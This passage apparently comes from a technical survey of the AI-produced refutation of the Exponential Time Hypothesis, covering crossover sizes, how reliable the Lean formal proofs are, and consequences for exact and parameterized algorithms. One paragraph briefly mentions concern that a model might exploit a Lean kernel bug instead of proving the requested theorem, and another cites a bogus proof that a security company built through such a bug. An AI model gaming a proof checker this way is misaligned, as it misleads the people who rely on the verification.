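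The limit depends on both the theorem and the estimated number of edge bits. A translation from 3-SAT that needed half as many edge bits would lower the limit to about $2^{3000}$. The limit, like the crossovers, also leaves out lower-order terms.

The same theorem shows that better pieces, if they exist, could improve the saving on formulas with $O(n)$ clauses from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to at most $\log n$. Majdoddin also considers other balanced ways of merging nodes, where each level uses only two of them, and proves that the saving cannot exceed the order of $(\log n)^3$. These ways of merging therefore cannot achieve a running time of $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for example.

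A much smaller crossover would require the exponent per edge bit to fall as a power of $K$. If the exponent were $K^{-0.1}$, the crossover for general 3-SAT would be at most about $2^{234}$, and if it were $K^{-0.5}$, the crossover would be about $2^{48}$. Majdoddin argues that such a decrease would require pieces that connect three or more merged groups at once. No one has constructed such pieces, and they might not be enough.

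OpenAI's algorithms work differently, and these limits do not apply to them. Dias and Lima prove a limit for the interpolation algorithm on random formulas, but it still allows a far larger saving than $\sqrt{\log n}$. They also show that the algorithm is slow on some very easy formulas. One example is a chain of clauses in which each variable implies the one before it. The chain has $n+1$ satisfying assignments, each a run of true variables followed by a run of false ones. The interpolation algorithm still needs at least $2^{80}$ steps on a chain of a million variables. No comparable limit is known for OpenAI's recursive algorithm, and Dias and Lima leave this as the next question.

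The table gives the base-2 logarithm of each input size. Some sources count variables and others count clauses, but for these formulas the choice changes the logarithm by at most two or three. A formula with one clause for every atom in the observable universe would have a logarithm of about 266.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | $\log_2$ of the size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, interpolation | All | Point where exhaustive search ends | $1.09 \times 10^{10}$ | Szeider |
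| OpenAI, recursive | All | Point where exhaustive search ends | 131,071 | Szeider |
| OpenAI, recursive | $O(n)$ clauses | Exhaustive search | Over $1.03 \times 10^9$ | Dias and Lima |
| OpenAI, recursive | Random, $m = 4.26n$ | Exhaustive search | Over $5.3 \times 10^{11}$ | Dias and Lima |
| OpenAI, recursive | $m = n$ | Best earlier algorithm | $4.4 \times 10^{10}$ (estimate) | Majdoddin |
| OpenAI, recursive | $m = 4.26n$ | Best earlier algorithm | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ (estimate) | Majdoddin |
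| Anthropic | $m = n$ | Exhaustive search | 8,046 | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Exhaustive search | 33,219 | Voss |
| Anthropic | $m = n$ | Best earlier algorithm | 33,858 | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic | $m = 4.26n$ | Best earlier algorithm | 552,042 | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic | General 3-SAT | Best earlier algorithm | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, improved | $m = n$ | Best earlier algorithm | 417 | Majdoddin |
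| Anthropic, improved | $m = 4.26n$ | Best earlier algorithm | 10,766 | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, improved | General 3-SAT | Best earlier algorithm | $8.6 \times 10^9$ (estimate) | Majdoddin |
| Any grid algorithm | General 3-SAT | Best earlier algorithm | At least about 6,000 | Majdoddin |

### Practical SAT solvers

A formula with a million variables is at about 20 on this scale. OpenAI's algorithms would search such a formula exhaustively, as they would any input that fits in a computer's memory. Anthropic's recursion could not save time either, even compared with a very slow algorithm. Majdoddin proves that the recursion's first useful level needs more than $2^{56}$ clauses, whatever the problem. Storing that many clauses at 12 bytes each would take almost an exabyte.

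Practical solvers are fast mainly because they exploit structure that many real formulas have and worst-case formulas may lack. When a modern SAT solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which choices caused the conflict and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Programs that count satisfying assignments split the formula into independent parts where they can, count each part once and store the result.

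Even a simple method that uses structure can be much faster than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima counted the satisfying assignments of 100 standard benchmark formulas with 20 variables each. Exhaustive search took 0.78 seconds on average, and eliminating the variables one at a time in a good order took 0.004 seconds. The elimination method is already hard to run at 50 variables because it needs tables with at least $2^{34}$ entries, but the best counting programs routinely handle formulas of that size.

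## What the Lean proofs check

Both companies released Lean proofs with their papers, and Novaknown quotes Science's report that Lean had formally verified the results. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A formalization of a result like this one has a short theorem statement and a very long proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses what people mean by a refutation of ETH.

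### The kernel and the axioms

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. For example, $B$ follows from $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$". The steps are much smaller than those in a printed proof, which is why formal proofs are so long. The kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, so this check doesn't require the AI models that wrote the proofs to be reliable.

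A bug in the kernel could let it accept a proof of a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that for many years people found very few such bugs in Lean. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and the number found rose briefly. Some people also worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, although Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run several independently written checkers on it, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a formally verified checker, con-leche. ETH was also refuted by two proofs that use different methods, so bugs would have had to let both through for the result to be wrong.

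A Lean proof also depends on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, all of which mathematicians use routinely. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped into classes. The axiom of choice picks an element from any non-empty collection.

Anyone who has the files can tell Lean to print the axioms behind a theorem, and an extra axiom is a reason to look more closely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that the security company built by exploiting a bug in Lean. The printed list showed a fourth axiom, which comes from the command `native_decide`. It lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The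 Lean developers fixed the memory-safety part of the bug within hours and the rest within five days.

### When the statement is wrong

A proof can pass all of these checks and still be worthless if its theorem is misstated. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* use the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd as an example. A careless or dishonest author could instead state that every prime $p$ with $p = 4$ is odd. Lean accepts a one-line proof of this, because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The kernel would then have accepted a theorem called `primes_are_odd` that doesn't show that any prime is odd.

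Mismatches are common, though usually less blatant than this. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland describes rechecking the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six different kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October had the same problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes his finding that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not even state the paper's main theorem. One example is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds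 that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

This is a reason to read formal statements, but it does not make Lean less useful for AI-written mathematics. Three papers from the same release have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists Buzzard's four questions about any such proof: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem in the file, whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, and whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Computers can do most of the work of answering the first three, but a person has to answer the fourth by reading the statements. This is harder for ETH than for most theorems because ETH is about running time.

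### How to state a running time in Lean

In Lean, as in ordinary mathematics, two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. Exhaustive search and OpenAI's algorithm both give the number of satisfying assignments, so as functions they are the same object, and it makes no sense to ask how long that object takes to compute. A formal theorem about time therefore has to define a machine, describe the algorithm as a program for it, and count the program's steps. For a fixed clause length $k$, such a theorem has roughly this form:

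$$\exists M\ \exists C\ \forall F:\quad M(F) = \#F \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{steps}_M(F) \le (n+m)^{C}\, 2^{C g(n)}.$$

Here $M$ is a program, $F$ is any k-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, $\#F$ is its number of satisfying assignments, and $g(n)$ is a function that grows more slowly than $n$.

Small changes to this line can make it trivial. For example, if the statement allowed a different program for each $n$, each program could look up the answers in a table, because there are only finitely many k-SAT formulas on $n$ variables without repeated clauses. The theorem would then be true whether or not ETH holds.

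The definition must also measure input size by the number of variables $n$, as ETH does. If it used the formula's length $L$ in bits instead, exhaustive search would already count as subexponential. A formula with a million different variables needs about 20 bits to name each one, so $L$ is at least about 20 million, and $2^n$ is at most about $2^{L/20}$. With more variables the names get longer, and the divisor grows without limit.

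The machine model must also be realistic. In the 1970s, Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon studied machines that multiply integers of any length in a single step and can also combine their bits. Such a machine can count satisfying assignments in polynomial time by packing exponentially many calculations into one enormous number, so a fast algorithm for it would not refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

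Few theorems in complexity theory had been formalized, so readers had little earlier work to compare the ETH statements with. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that this may be because the field has a very large de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one.

A formal statement is easier to check when Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, already has one, as it does for some famous problems in pure mathematics. Mathlib had a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem before an Anthropic model formalized the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed that the model's statement matched Mathlib's, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove Mathlib's statement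 of the Riemann Hypothesis, one day after he released them. In both cases, someone other than the prover had settled what the theorem should be, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic supplied their own formal statements with the ETH proofs.

### OpenAI's weaker theorem

OpenAI's Lean proof gives the running time

$$2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which has one more factor of $\log\log n$ in the exponent than the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI discloses the difference in a document about the scope of the Lean proof, which refers readers to the manuscript for the sharper bound.

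The weaker bound still refutes ETH, because for any constant $C$

$$\frac{C(\log\log n)^2}{\sqrt{\log n}} \longrightarrow 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

With base-2 logarithms and $n = 2^{2^j}$, the fraction is $Cj^2/2^{j/2}$, which is about $3.1C$ for $j = 10$, $0.39C$ for $j = 20$ and $0.0015C$ for $j = 40$.

The extra factor doesn't affect the refutation, but it greatly increases the number of variables at which the saving begins. With the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent in the Lean theorem stays below $n$ only above $2^{65{,}536}$ variables, compared with 65,536 for the manuscript's exponent.

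The formal bound has the same form as the manuscript's bound for the interpolation algorithm in its main text, when that algorithm runs on formulas with $O(n)$ clauses. The Lean proof therefore probably follows that algorithm and leaves out the recursive one in Appendix D, which gives the sharper bound. If so, outside researchers' findings about the recursive algorithm, including the input sizes at which it begins to save time, depend on the written proof alone.

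### Anthropic's Lean proof and its paper

Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, with the sharper bound. Both companies announced this bound, but Lean has checked it only for Anthropic's algorithm.

AI models wrote this Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof. This is the main complaint in Novaknown's article. The complaint is fair about the comparison, since two instances of a model are likely to overlook the same things. It doesn't apply to the logical steps, because Lean's kernel checks those and is not an AI model.

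If the Lean proof differs from the printed one, the theorem is still true, but the printed proof might contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. The two do seem to differ in detail, since the Lean version begins to beat exhaustive search only at a far larger input size than the paper's version.

If the formal statement differs from the printed theorem, however, Lean has checked a different result. Anthropic acknowledges in the notes accompanying the files that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." It kept the file containing the statement short so that a reader could compare it with the paper. When the company wrote the paper's Appendix E, it knew of no one who had done so.

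### From the formal machine to an ordinary computer

Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Such a model usually lets a program read or write any memory cell in one step. A Turing machine, the best-known theoretical machine, has to move along a tape one cell at a time. Theoretical machines are easier to define and reason about in a formal proof, but a result about one has to be carried over to the papers' model.

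Carlos Toledo, who replicates Lean proofs independently, pointed out on October 26, the day of the announcements, that this step was informal in both cases. Complexity theorists would hardly worry about it. Reasonable machine models can imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so $T$ steps on one take at most about $T^a$ steps on another, for some constant $a$. If $T = 2^{f(n)}$, then

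$$T^a = 2^{a f(n)},$$

and if $f(n)$ is $o(n)$, so is $a f(n)$. The slowdown only changes the hidden constant. An ordinary exponential algorithm is more fragile. If imitation squared the number of steps, a $1.3^n$ algorithm would become a $1.69^n$ algorithm, and a $1.5^n$ algorithm would become slower than exhaustive search.

The argument works only if the formal machine is reasonable, and an error in its definition could hide an unrealistic operation like the one Hartmanis and Simon studied. On November 6, Toledo reported machine checks that close this gap for both companies' proofs, along with a formal bound on the running time in the model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown also cites a report by the news site ShiftDelete that outside researchers had closed the gap between November 2 and 5.

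Toledo's own records list several limitations:

- Some of the steps that connect the two models are still in prose.
- The proofs he checked are modified copies of the companies' files.
- Claude agents wrote the connecting proof, and another AI agent approved the work on its library.

The modified copies are a minor issue, because Lean checks each copy from scratch and a reader only has to check that the changes preserve the statement's meaning. The prose steps deserve as much trust as a routine argument in an ordinary paper. The use of Claude matters most for the definitions, because the kernel doesn't check whether a definition of an ordinary computer is a good one. It also makes Toledo's work less independent of Anthropic's, although he didn't work for the company and disclosed how he made his tools.

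### The people who read the statements

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined OpenAI's formal statement in the same note where he calculated the algorithms' size thresholds. He concludes that it correctly states the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not judge whether the proof is correct, which the kernel checks. Novaknown's table of human readers omits him, but his reading is the most useful so far because he is an expert on satisfiability and compared the formal statement with the intended result.

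Totó Busnello, a volunteer, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. His reading could catch an impossible assumption or a strange definition of a formula, but not a difference between the bound in Anthropic's formal theorem and the one printed in its paper.

To refute the hypothesis, a Lean theorem doesn't have to match the bound in the paper. It only has to state correctly that one program solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ time. Szeider's reading and the kernel's check together establish this for OpenAI's theorem, and Anthropic's proof supports the same conclusion by a different route. For errors in the definitions to undermine the refutation, Szeider and Busnello would both have to have missed one in OpenAI's files, and Anthropic's statement would have to contain an error of its own.

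Toledo notes that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". Software cannot prove this match, because the textbook definition is in English and a person would have to check any formal version against it. The same is true of every formalized theorem, including those in Mathlib, though many more people have read and used Mathlib's definitions.

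Someone who knows both Lean and complexity theory still needs to compare Anthropic's short statement file line by line with the theorem in its paper. That is a small job, but checking the printed proofs will take much longer. Researchers who want to improve the algorithms or apply their ideas elsewhere will mostly work from the papers, where a mistake could mislead them even though the theorem is true.

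## Exact and parameterized algorithms after the refutation

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane used reductions to link 3-SAT to many other problems. These reductions were once part of the case for ETH, but since October 2026 they have yielded algorithms for those problems.

### How a SERF reduction works

A SERF reduction (short for subexponential reduction family) from problem A to problem B is a family of procedures, one for each $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $s$ be the size of an instance of A, for example its number of vertices. The procedure for $\varepsilon$ runs in about $2^{\varepsilon s}$ time and calls an algorithm for B on instances of size at most $C_\varepsilon s$. The constant $C_\varepsilon$ may grow very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If B has a $2^{\delta s}$ algorithm for every $\delta > 0$, choosing $\delta = \varepsilon/C_\varepsilon$ solves A in time

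$$2^{\varepsilon s}\cdot 2^{\delta C_\varepsilon s} = 2^{2\varepsilon s}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, A is subexponential too. Sparsification is a reduction of this kind, from k-SAT with size measured in variables to k-SAT with size measured in clauses.

Independent Set, the problem of finding $t$ vertices of a graph with no edges between them, reduces to a single formula. It has a variable for each of the $n$ vertices, a clause $(\lnot x_u \lor \lnot x_v)$ for each edge, and a circuit that counts the chosen vertices. Chen and colleagues show that the number of gates in this circuit is proportional to $n$. The circuit adds the bits in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, so stage $j$ performs about $n/2^j$ additions of $j$-bit numbers, and $1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + \cdots = 2$. The formula therefore has $O(n)$ variables, and the new algorithms solve it in $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log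 n})}$ time, however many edges the graph has.

Vertex Cover can also be solved faster, because the vertices outside an independent set touch every edge and so form a vertex cover. To decide whether a large graph has a vertex cover of at most $k$ vertices, one can first shrink it to at most $2k$ vertices in polynomial time with a classical preprocessing step. Solving the problem on the smaller graph then takes $2^{o(k)}$ time, which ETH had ruled out.

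*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) gives both problems as examples from two classes in which SERF reductions cover every problem. A problem in the class SNP asks whether there is a relation, such as a set $S$ of vertices, that passes a fixed test on every small group of elements. For Independent Set, the test is that no edge joins two members of $S$. Size-constrained SNP adds a condition on the number of elements in $S$. The size $s$ is the number of bits needed to write down the relation, which is $n$ for a set of vertices but about $n^2$ for a set of edges. Membership in either class therefore does not guarantee an algorithm that is subexponential in $n$.

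### Problems with long conditions

Some problems have conditions that each involve many variables. In Exact-One Hitting Set, one of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems from 1972, the input is a family of subsets of an $r$-element set, and the task is to choose elements so that every subset contains exactly one chosen element. There may be far more than $r$ subsets, and each may be large.

Chen and colleagues treat each subset as an equation that sets the sum of its variables to 1. By linear algebra, at most $r+1$ equations are needed, because the others follow from them. Short clauses forbid two chosen elements in the same subset, and one long clause per remaining subset requires at least one. The chain of extra bits described earlier for OpenAI's algorithm then replaces the long clauses, and each of the two resulting formulas has at most $2r$ variables.

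For the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, the two formulas have six and four satisfying assignments. The difference, two, is the number of solutions, which are $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$.

Chen and colleagues do not claim to have discovered the running time. An October 29 entry in a public online catalogue of consequences of the new algorithms already gave a method for long clauses that, combined with the linear algebra, achieves the same rate. Chen and colleagues' chain needs fewer extra variables.

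Listing solutions can take longer than counting them. A biclique in a bipartite graph consists of some vertices from each side with every possible edge between the two groups, and it is maximal if no larger biclique contains it. Some $n$-vertex bipartite graphs have about $2^{n/2}$ maximal bicliques, so any method that lists them takes at least that long. *Counting Maximal Bicliques in Large Sparse Bipartite Graphs by Degeneracy-Anchored Enumeration* (2026) counts them in subexponential time by subtracting one 4-SAT count from another.

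The table gives some of the earlier bounds, with $n$ as the number of elements or vertices.

| Problem | Earlier bound | Why $O(n)$ variables are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-One Hitting Set | $1.1674^n$ | At most $n+1$ subsets matter |
| Independent Dominating Set | $1.3351^n$ | One long clause per vertex |
| Counting dominating sets | $1.5002^n$ | One long clause per vertex |
| Counting maximal bicliques | $1.3954^n$ | Two bits per vertex and a chain |

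Researchers are still improving exponential-time algorithms. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) lowers the bound for counting dominating sets from $1.5002^n$ to $1.4815^n$. The subexponential method is faster only on graphs far too large for any computer to store, so the $1.4815^n$ algorithm is more useful.

The refutation helps with only some instances of Max-3-SAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Majdoddin shows that Anthropic's recursion can count the assignments that satisfy exactly $j$ clauses, for every $j$, in $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ time. This is subexponential in $n$ if there are $O(n)$ clauses. Sparsification does not help with denser formulas, because it preserves which assignments satisfy the whole formula but not how many clauses the other assignments satisfy. *Finding Hypercliques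 Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that the refutation of ETH has no evident consequence for the general problem. A different result, *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), led to a faster but still exponential algorithm for general Max-3-SAT.

### Encodings with $n \log n$ variables

A solution to the Traveling Salesman problem is an order of $n$ cities. Naming the city at each position takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the natural formula has at least $N = n\log_2 n$ variables. Even the better of the two new bounds, the one for formulas with few clauses, then has an exponent of order

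$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{\log N}} \approx \frac{n\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} = n\sqrt{\log n}.$$

This exceeds $n$ by a factor that grows with $n$. For 65,536 cities, $N$ is 1,048,576. The general bound, with its hidden constant set to 1, allows about $2^{1{,}013{,}000}$ steps, whereas the 1962 dynamic programming algorithm takes roughly $2^{65{,}536}$.

Since $N/\log N$ is about $n$, such an encoding would give a subexponential algorithm only if 3-SAT could be solved in $2^{o(N/\log N)}$ time. That would require reducing the exponent by more than a factor of $\log N$, and the new algorithms reduce it by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$. Majdoddin's limit for grid algorithms, the family that includes Anthropic's, is a factor of about $\log N$, so a grid algorithm would at best bring the running time for these problems back to $2^{O(n)}$.

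Subset Sum asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target. Writing down a solution takes only $n$ bits, but checking it requires adding the chosen numbers. In hard instances each number has about $n$ bits, so a circuit that adds $n$ of them has about $n^2$ gates, each with its own variable. According to Computational Complexity, the best algorithm for Subset Sum still takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ time.

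Gaspers encountered the $n\log n$ obstacle in problems whose solutions must be connected. In Connected Dominating Set, every vertex of a graph must be in the chosen set or adjacent to a member of it, and the chosen vertices must form one connected piece. The natural way to encode connectedness is to record each vertex's parent in a spanning tree, which again takes $n\log n$ bits.

These problems are not evidently in SNP either. If a structure passes a test on every small group of elements, it still passes after we delete an element. But deleting a vertex can disconnect a connected graph, as happens when we remove the middle vertex of a three-vertex path. Chen and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It can count the induced subgraphs in which every vertex has exactly two neighbours, but these may consist of several separate cycles.

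Gaspers knew of no subexponential algorithm for Connected Dominating Set. He used a different method to lower the bound for algorithms with polynomial memory from $1.8619^n$ to $1.6991^n$. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs* also leaves three kinds of problem outside the known reductions: those about connectivity, those with real-valued weights, and those that require a graph without cycles. Feedback Vertex Set, which asks for a small set of vertices whose removal destroys every cycle, might still have a SERF reduction to 3-SAT, but nobody has found one.

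### Ways round the obstacle

Chen and colleagues cite an unsigned manuscript dated October 29, *Connected dominating set via monomial-weighted SAT counting*. The manuscript avoids the obstacle by counting solutions instead of certifying that one is connected.

*Solving connectivity problems parameterized by treewidth in single exponential time* (Cygan, Nederlof and colleagues, 2011) introduced Cut & Count, a technique that also uses parity, weights and random choices. It puts each chosen vertex on the left or the right, with neighbours on the same side and one fixed vertex on the left. If the chosen set has $c$ connected pieces, there are $2^{c-1}$ ways to do this, because every piece except the one with the fixed vertex can go on either side. This number is odd only when $c = 1$, so the total count over all chosen sets is odd exactly when the number of connected solutions is odd.

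The encoding needs two bits per vertex and clauses of at most four literals for the sides. The number of connected solutions might itself be even, so the method gives the vertices random weights, which with good probability make one solution lighter than all the others. It then counts the solutions of each total weight separately, which reveals the lightest one.

This argument is short enough to check by hand, and it makes the manuscript's claim believable. Gaspers's obstacle applies to a formula that must express connectedness directly, but a randomized algorithm can avoid it. The same count would work for Connected Vertex Cover, whose other conditions are all short clauses.

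Cluster Editing asks whether at most $k$ edge insertions and deletions can turn a graph into groups of vertices with every possible edge inside each group and none between groups. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that a $2^{o(k)}$ algorithm exists, but ETH implied that none does. The refutation reopened the question but did not answer it, because a solution divides the vertices into many groups and recording each vertex's group takes too many bits.

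*Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) solves Cluster Editing by calling a 3-SAT algorithm. For any chosen $r$, its algorithm makes $2^{O(k\log r/r)}$ calls, each on a formula with at most $c_r k$ clauses. A larger $r$ means fewer calls but longer formulas. Each call takes $2^{o(k)}$ time for any fixed $r$, and $\log r/r$ can be made as small as we like by increasing $r$, so the whole algorithm takes $2^{o(k)}$ time, which proves the conjecture.

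### Nondeterministic time

A nondeterministic Turing machine can guess bits as it runs, and it accepts if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. If such a machine runs for $T$ steps, an ordinary machine can get the same answer by trying every sequence of guesses, which takes $2^{O(T)}$ time. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the refutation gives a faster simulation for machines with several tapes. According to Computational Complexity, it lowers the exponent from order $T$ to order

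$$\frac{T\,(\log\log T)^3}{\sqrt{\log T}}.$$

This does not follow from the usual translation into 3-SAT. Even the most compact version has about $T\log T$ variables, so the simulation would be slower than trying all the guesses.

A 1977 construction by John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant avoids the extra logarithm. It divides the tapes into blocks of $b$ cells and the computation into intervals of $b$ steps, and keeps the machine within one block on each tape during an interval. Each interval then depends on only a few earlier ones and receives about $b$ bits from each. There are $T/b$ intervals, so the total is $O(T)$ bits. The conditions linking the intervals are long, but Strassle and Subercaseaux's extension of OpenAI's contraction theorem covers conditions on up to $n^{9/10}$ variables. This gives an exponent of $O(T/\sqrt{\log T})$.

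The simulation applies to every problem in NP, but its running time depends on $T$, the number of steps needed to check a solution. Just reading a tour of $n$ cities takes about $n\log n$ steps, so the simulation still doesn't give a faster algorithm for the Traveling Salesman problem.

### Finding a clique of size $k$

Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of the input size $n$ and a second number $k$, often the size of the solution. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if an algorithm solves it in $f(k)\cdot n^c$ time for some computable function $f$ and a constant $c$ independent of $k$. Vertex Cover is FPT, but nobody has found such an algorithm for k-Clique, the problem of finding $k$ vertices with an edge between every two of them.

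ETH implied the stronger statement that no algorithm solves k-Clique in $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$ time. The proof uses a reduction from 3-colouring, the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ, which takes subexponential time exactly when 3-SAT does. The reduction divides the $N$ vertices into $k$ groups and lists all valid colourings of each group, at most $3^{N/k}$ of them. It makes each listed colouring a vertex of a new graph, and joins two colourings of different groups if together they give neighbours different colours. A clique of size $k$ in the new graph then gives a valid colouring of the whole original graph. The new graph has at most $n = k\cdot 3^{N/k}$ vertices, so if $k$ grows slowly enough with $N$, an $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$ algorithm for k-Clique would colour the original graph in $2^{o(N)}$ time.

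That is no longer a contradiction, but it does not give a faster algorithm for k-Clique, because most graphs do not come from a colouring problem. The usual fast method finds all cliques of size $k/3$, then uses matrix multiplication to look for three that together form a $k$-clique. It takes $O(n^{\omega k/3})$ time when $k$ is divisible by 3, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), $\omega$ is now at most $9/4$, which gives $n^{0.75k}$. For $k = 30$ this is $n^{22.5}$, compared with about $n^{30}$ for trying every set of 30 vertices.

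Brunner and colleagues cite the paper *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. The k-Clique hypothesis is normally the claim that the exponent $\omega k/3$ is optimal, so judging by the title, there is a faster algorithm. An $n^{o(k)}$ algorithm would be a much larger improvement, and researchers seeking replacements for ETH still assume that no such algorithm exists.

### Why M[1] collapsed and W[1] did not

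W[1] is the class of parameterized problems that can be reduced to k-Clique in a way that preserves fixed-parameter tractability. The standard assumption is that FPT ≠ W[1], meaning that k-Clique is not FPT. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption may still hold now that ETH has been refuted.

Before the refutation, researchers had proved that ETH holds exactly when M[1], a class contained in W[1], differs from FPT. The central problem in M[1] is 3-SAT with few variables relative to the input length. Its parameter $k$ is the number of variables $n$ divided by $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the input length, including padding. Exhaustive search takes about $2^{k\log_2 N} = N^k$ steps, so it does not show that the problem is FPT.

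Suppose 3-SAT has an algorithm with exponent $h(n)$, and for every $k$ we can compute a size $T(k)$ from which $h(n) \le n/k$. If $n \ge T(k)$, then

$$2^{h(n)} \le 2^{n/k} = 2^{\log_2 N} = N.$$

If $n < T(k)$, the running time depends only on $k$, apart from polynomial factors. The problem is therefore FPT, and so is every problem in M[1]. Conversely, suppose an algorithm takes $f(k)N^c$ time. If we pad an ordinary 3-SAT instance to length $N = 2^{n/k}$, the algorithm solves it in $f(k)\cdot 2^{cn/k}$ time, and we can make $c/k$ as small as we like by choosing a large $k$.

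Requiring $T(k)$ to be computable gives a third version of ETH, weaker than the original and uniform versions. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum distinguish the three in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, along with three corresponding definitions of fixed-parameter tractability. The exponents of the new algorithms have explicit formulas, so the algorithms refute all three versions of ETH. It follows that M[1] = FPT.

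The function $f(k)$ is enormous. For $k = 10$, even with the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ falls below $n/10$ only when there are more than about $2^{20{,}500}$ variables. For smaller instances, the argument allows exhaustive search.

M[1] is contained in W[1], but nobody has shown that they are equal. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter 2026) shows what happens if one tries to solve k-Clique through satisfiability. The formula uses $\log_2 n$ bits to name each of the $k$ chosen vertices. For a path on three vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$, the names could be 00, 01 and 10. With $k = 2$, the formula has four variables and one clause for each assignment that does not name two adjacent vertices. The clause $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4)$ rules out 0010, because $a$ and $c$ are not neighbours.

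There are only $k\log_2 n$ variables, as in M[1]'s central problem, but the clauses have up to $2\log_2 n$ literals. With 1,000 vertices and $k = 5$, there are 50 variables and up to 20 literals per clause. The new algorithms don't help because they need a fixed clause length.

Before the refutation, researchers had asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH, as it would if M[1] and W[1] were equal. Now that ETH is known to be false, a proof that the two classes are equal would put k-Clique in FPT and overturn the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1].

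### Lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

Molter uses the same kind of calculation to recover lower bounds that used to depend on ETH. Suppose a reduction turns k-Clique on $n$ vertices into a problem whose parameter $p$ is at most $g(k)\log_2 n$. An algorithm that solves this problem in $2^{o(p)}$ time, with computable size thresholds, takes at most about $n$ steps on large instances, and its running time on smaller ones is bounded by a function of $k$. That would make k-Clique FPT. So if k-Clique is not FPT, no such algorithm exists, and the argument doesn't assume anything about how long 3-SAT takes.

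Applying it to the formula for k-Clique shows that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length has no such $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm unless FPT = W[1]. OpenAI's and Anthropic's theorems therefore probably require a fixed clause length, even with better constructions.

The table compares some of the running times that ETH ruled out with those that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out. It omits polynomial factors, and every entry in the last column with a little-$o$ requires computable thresholds.

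| Problem | Parameter | Under ETH | Under FPT ≠ W[1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, any clause length | Variables $n$ | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{o(n)}$ |
| Independent Set | Treewidth $t$ | $2^{o(t)}$ | $2^{o(t)}$ |
| Chromatic Number | Treewidth $t$ | $2^{o(t\log t)}$ | $2^{o(t\log t)}$ |
| Independent Set | Linear rank-width $p$ | $2^{o(p^2)}$ | $2^{o(p^2)}$ |
| Cycle Packing | Width $p$ of a given path decomposition | $2^{o(p\log p)}$ | $2^{o(p\log p)}$ |
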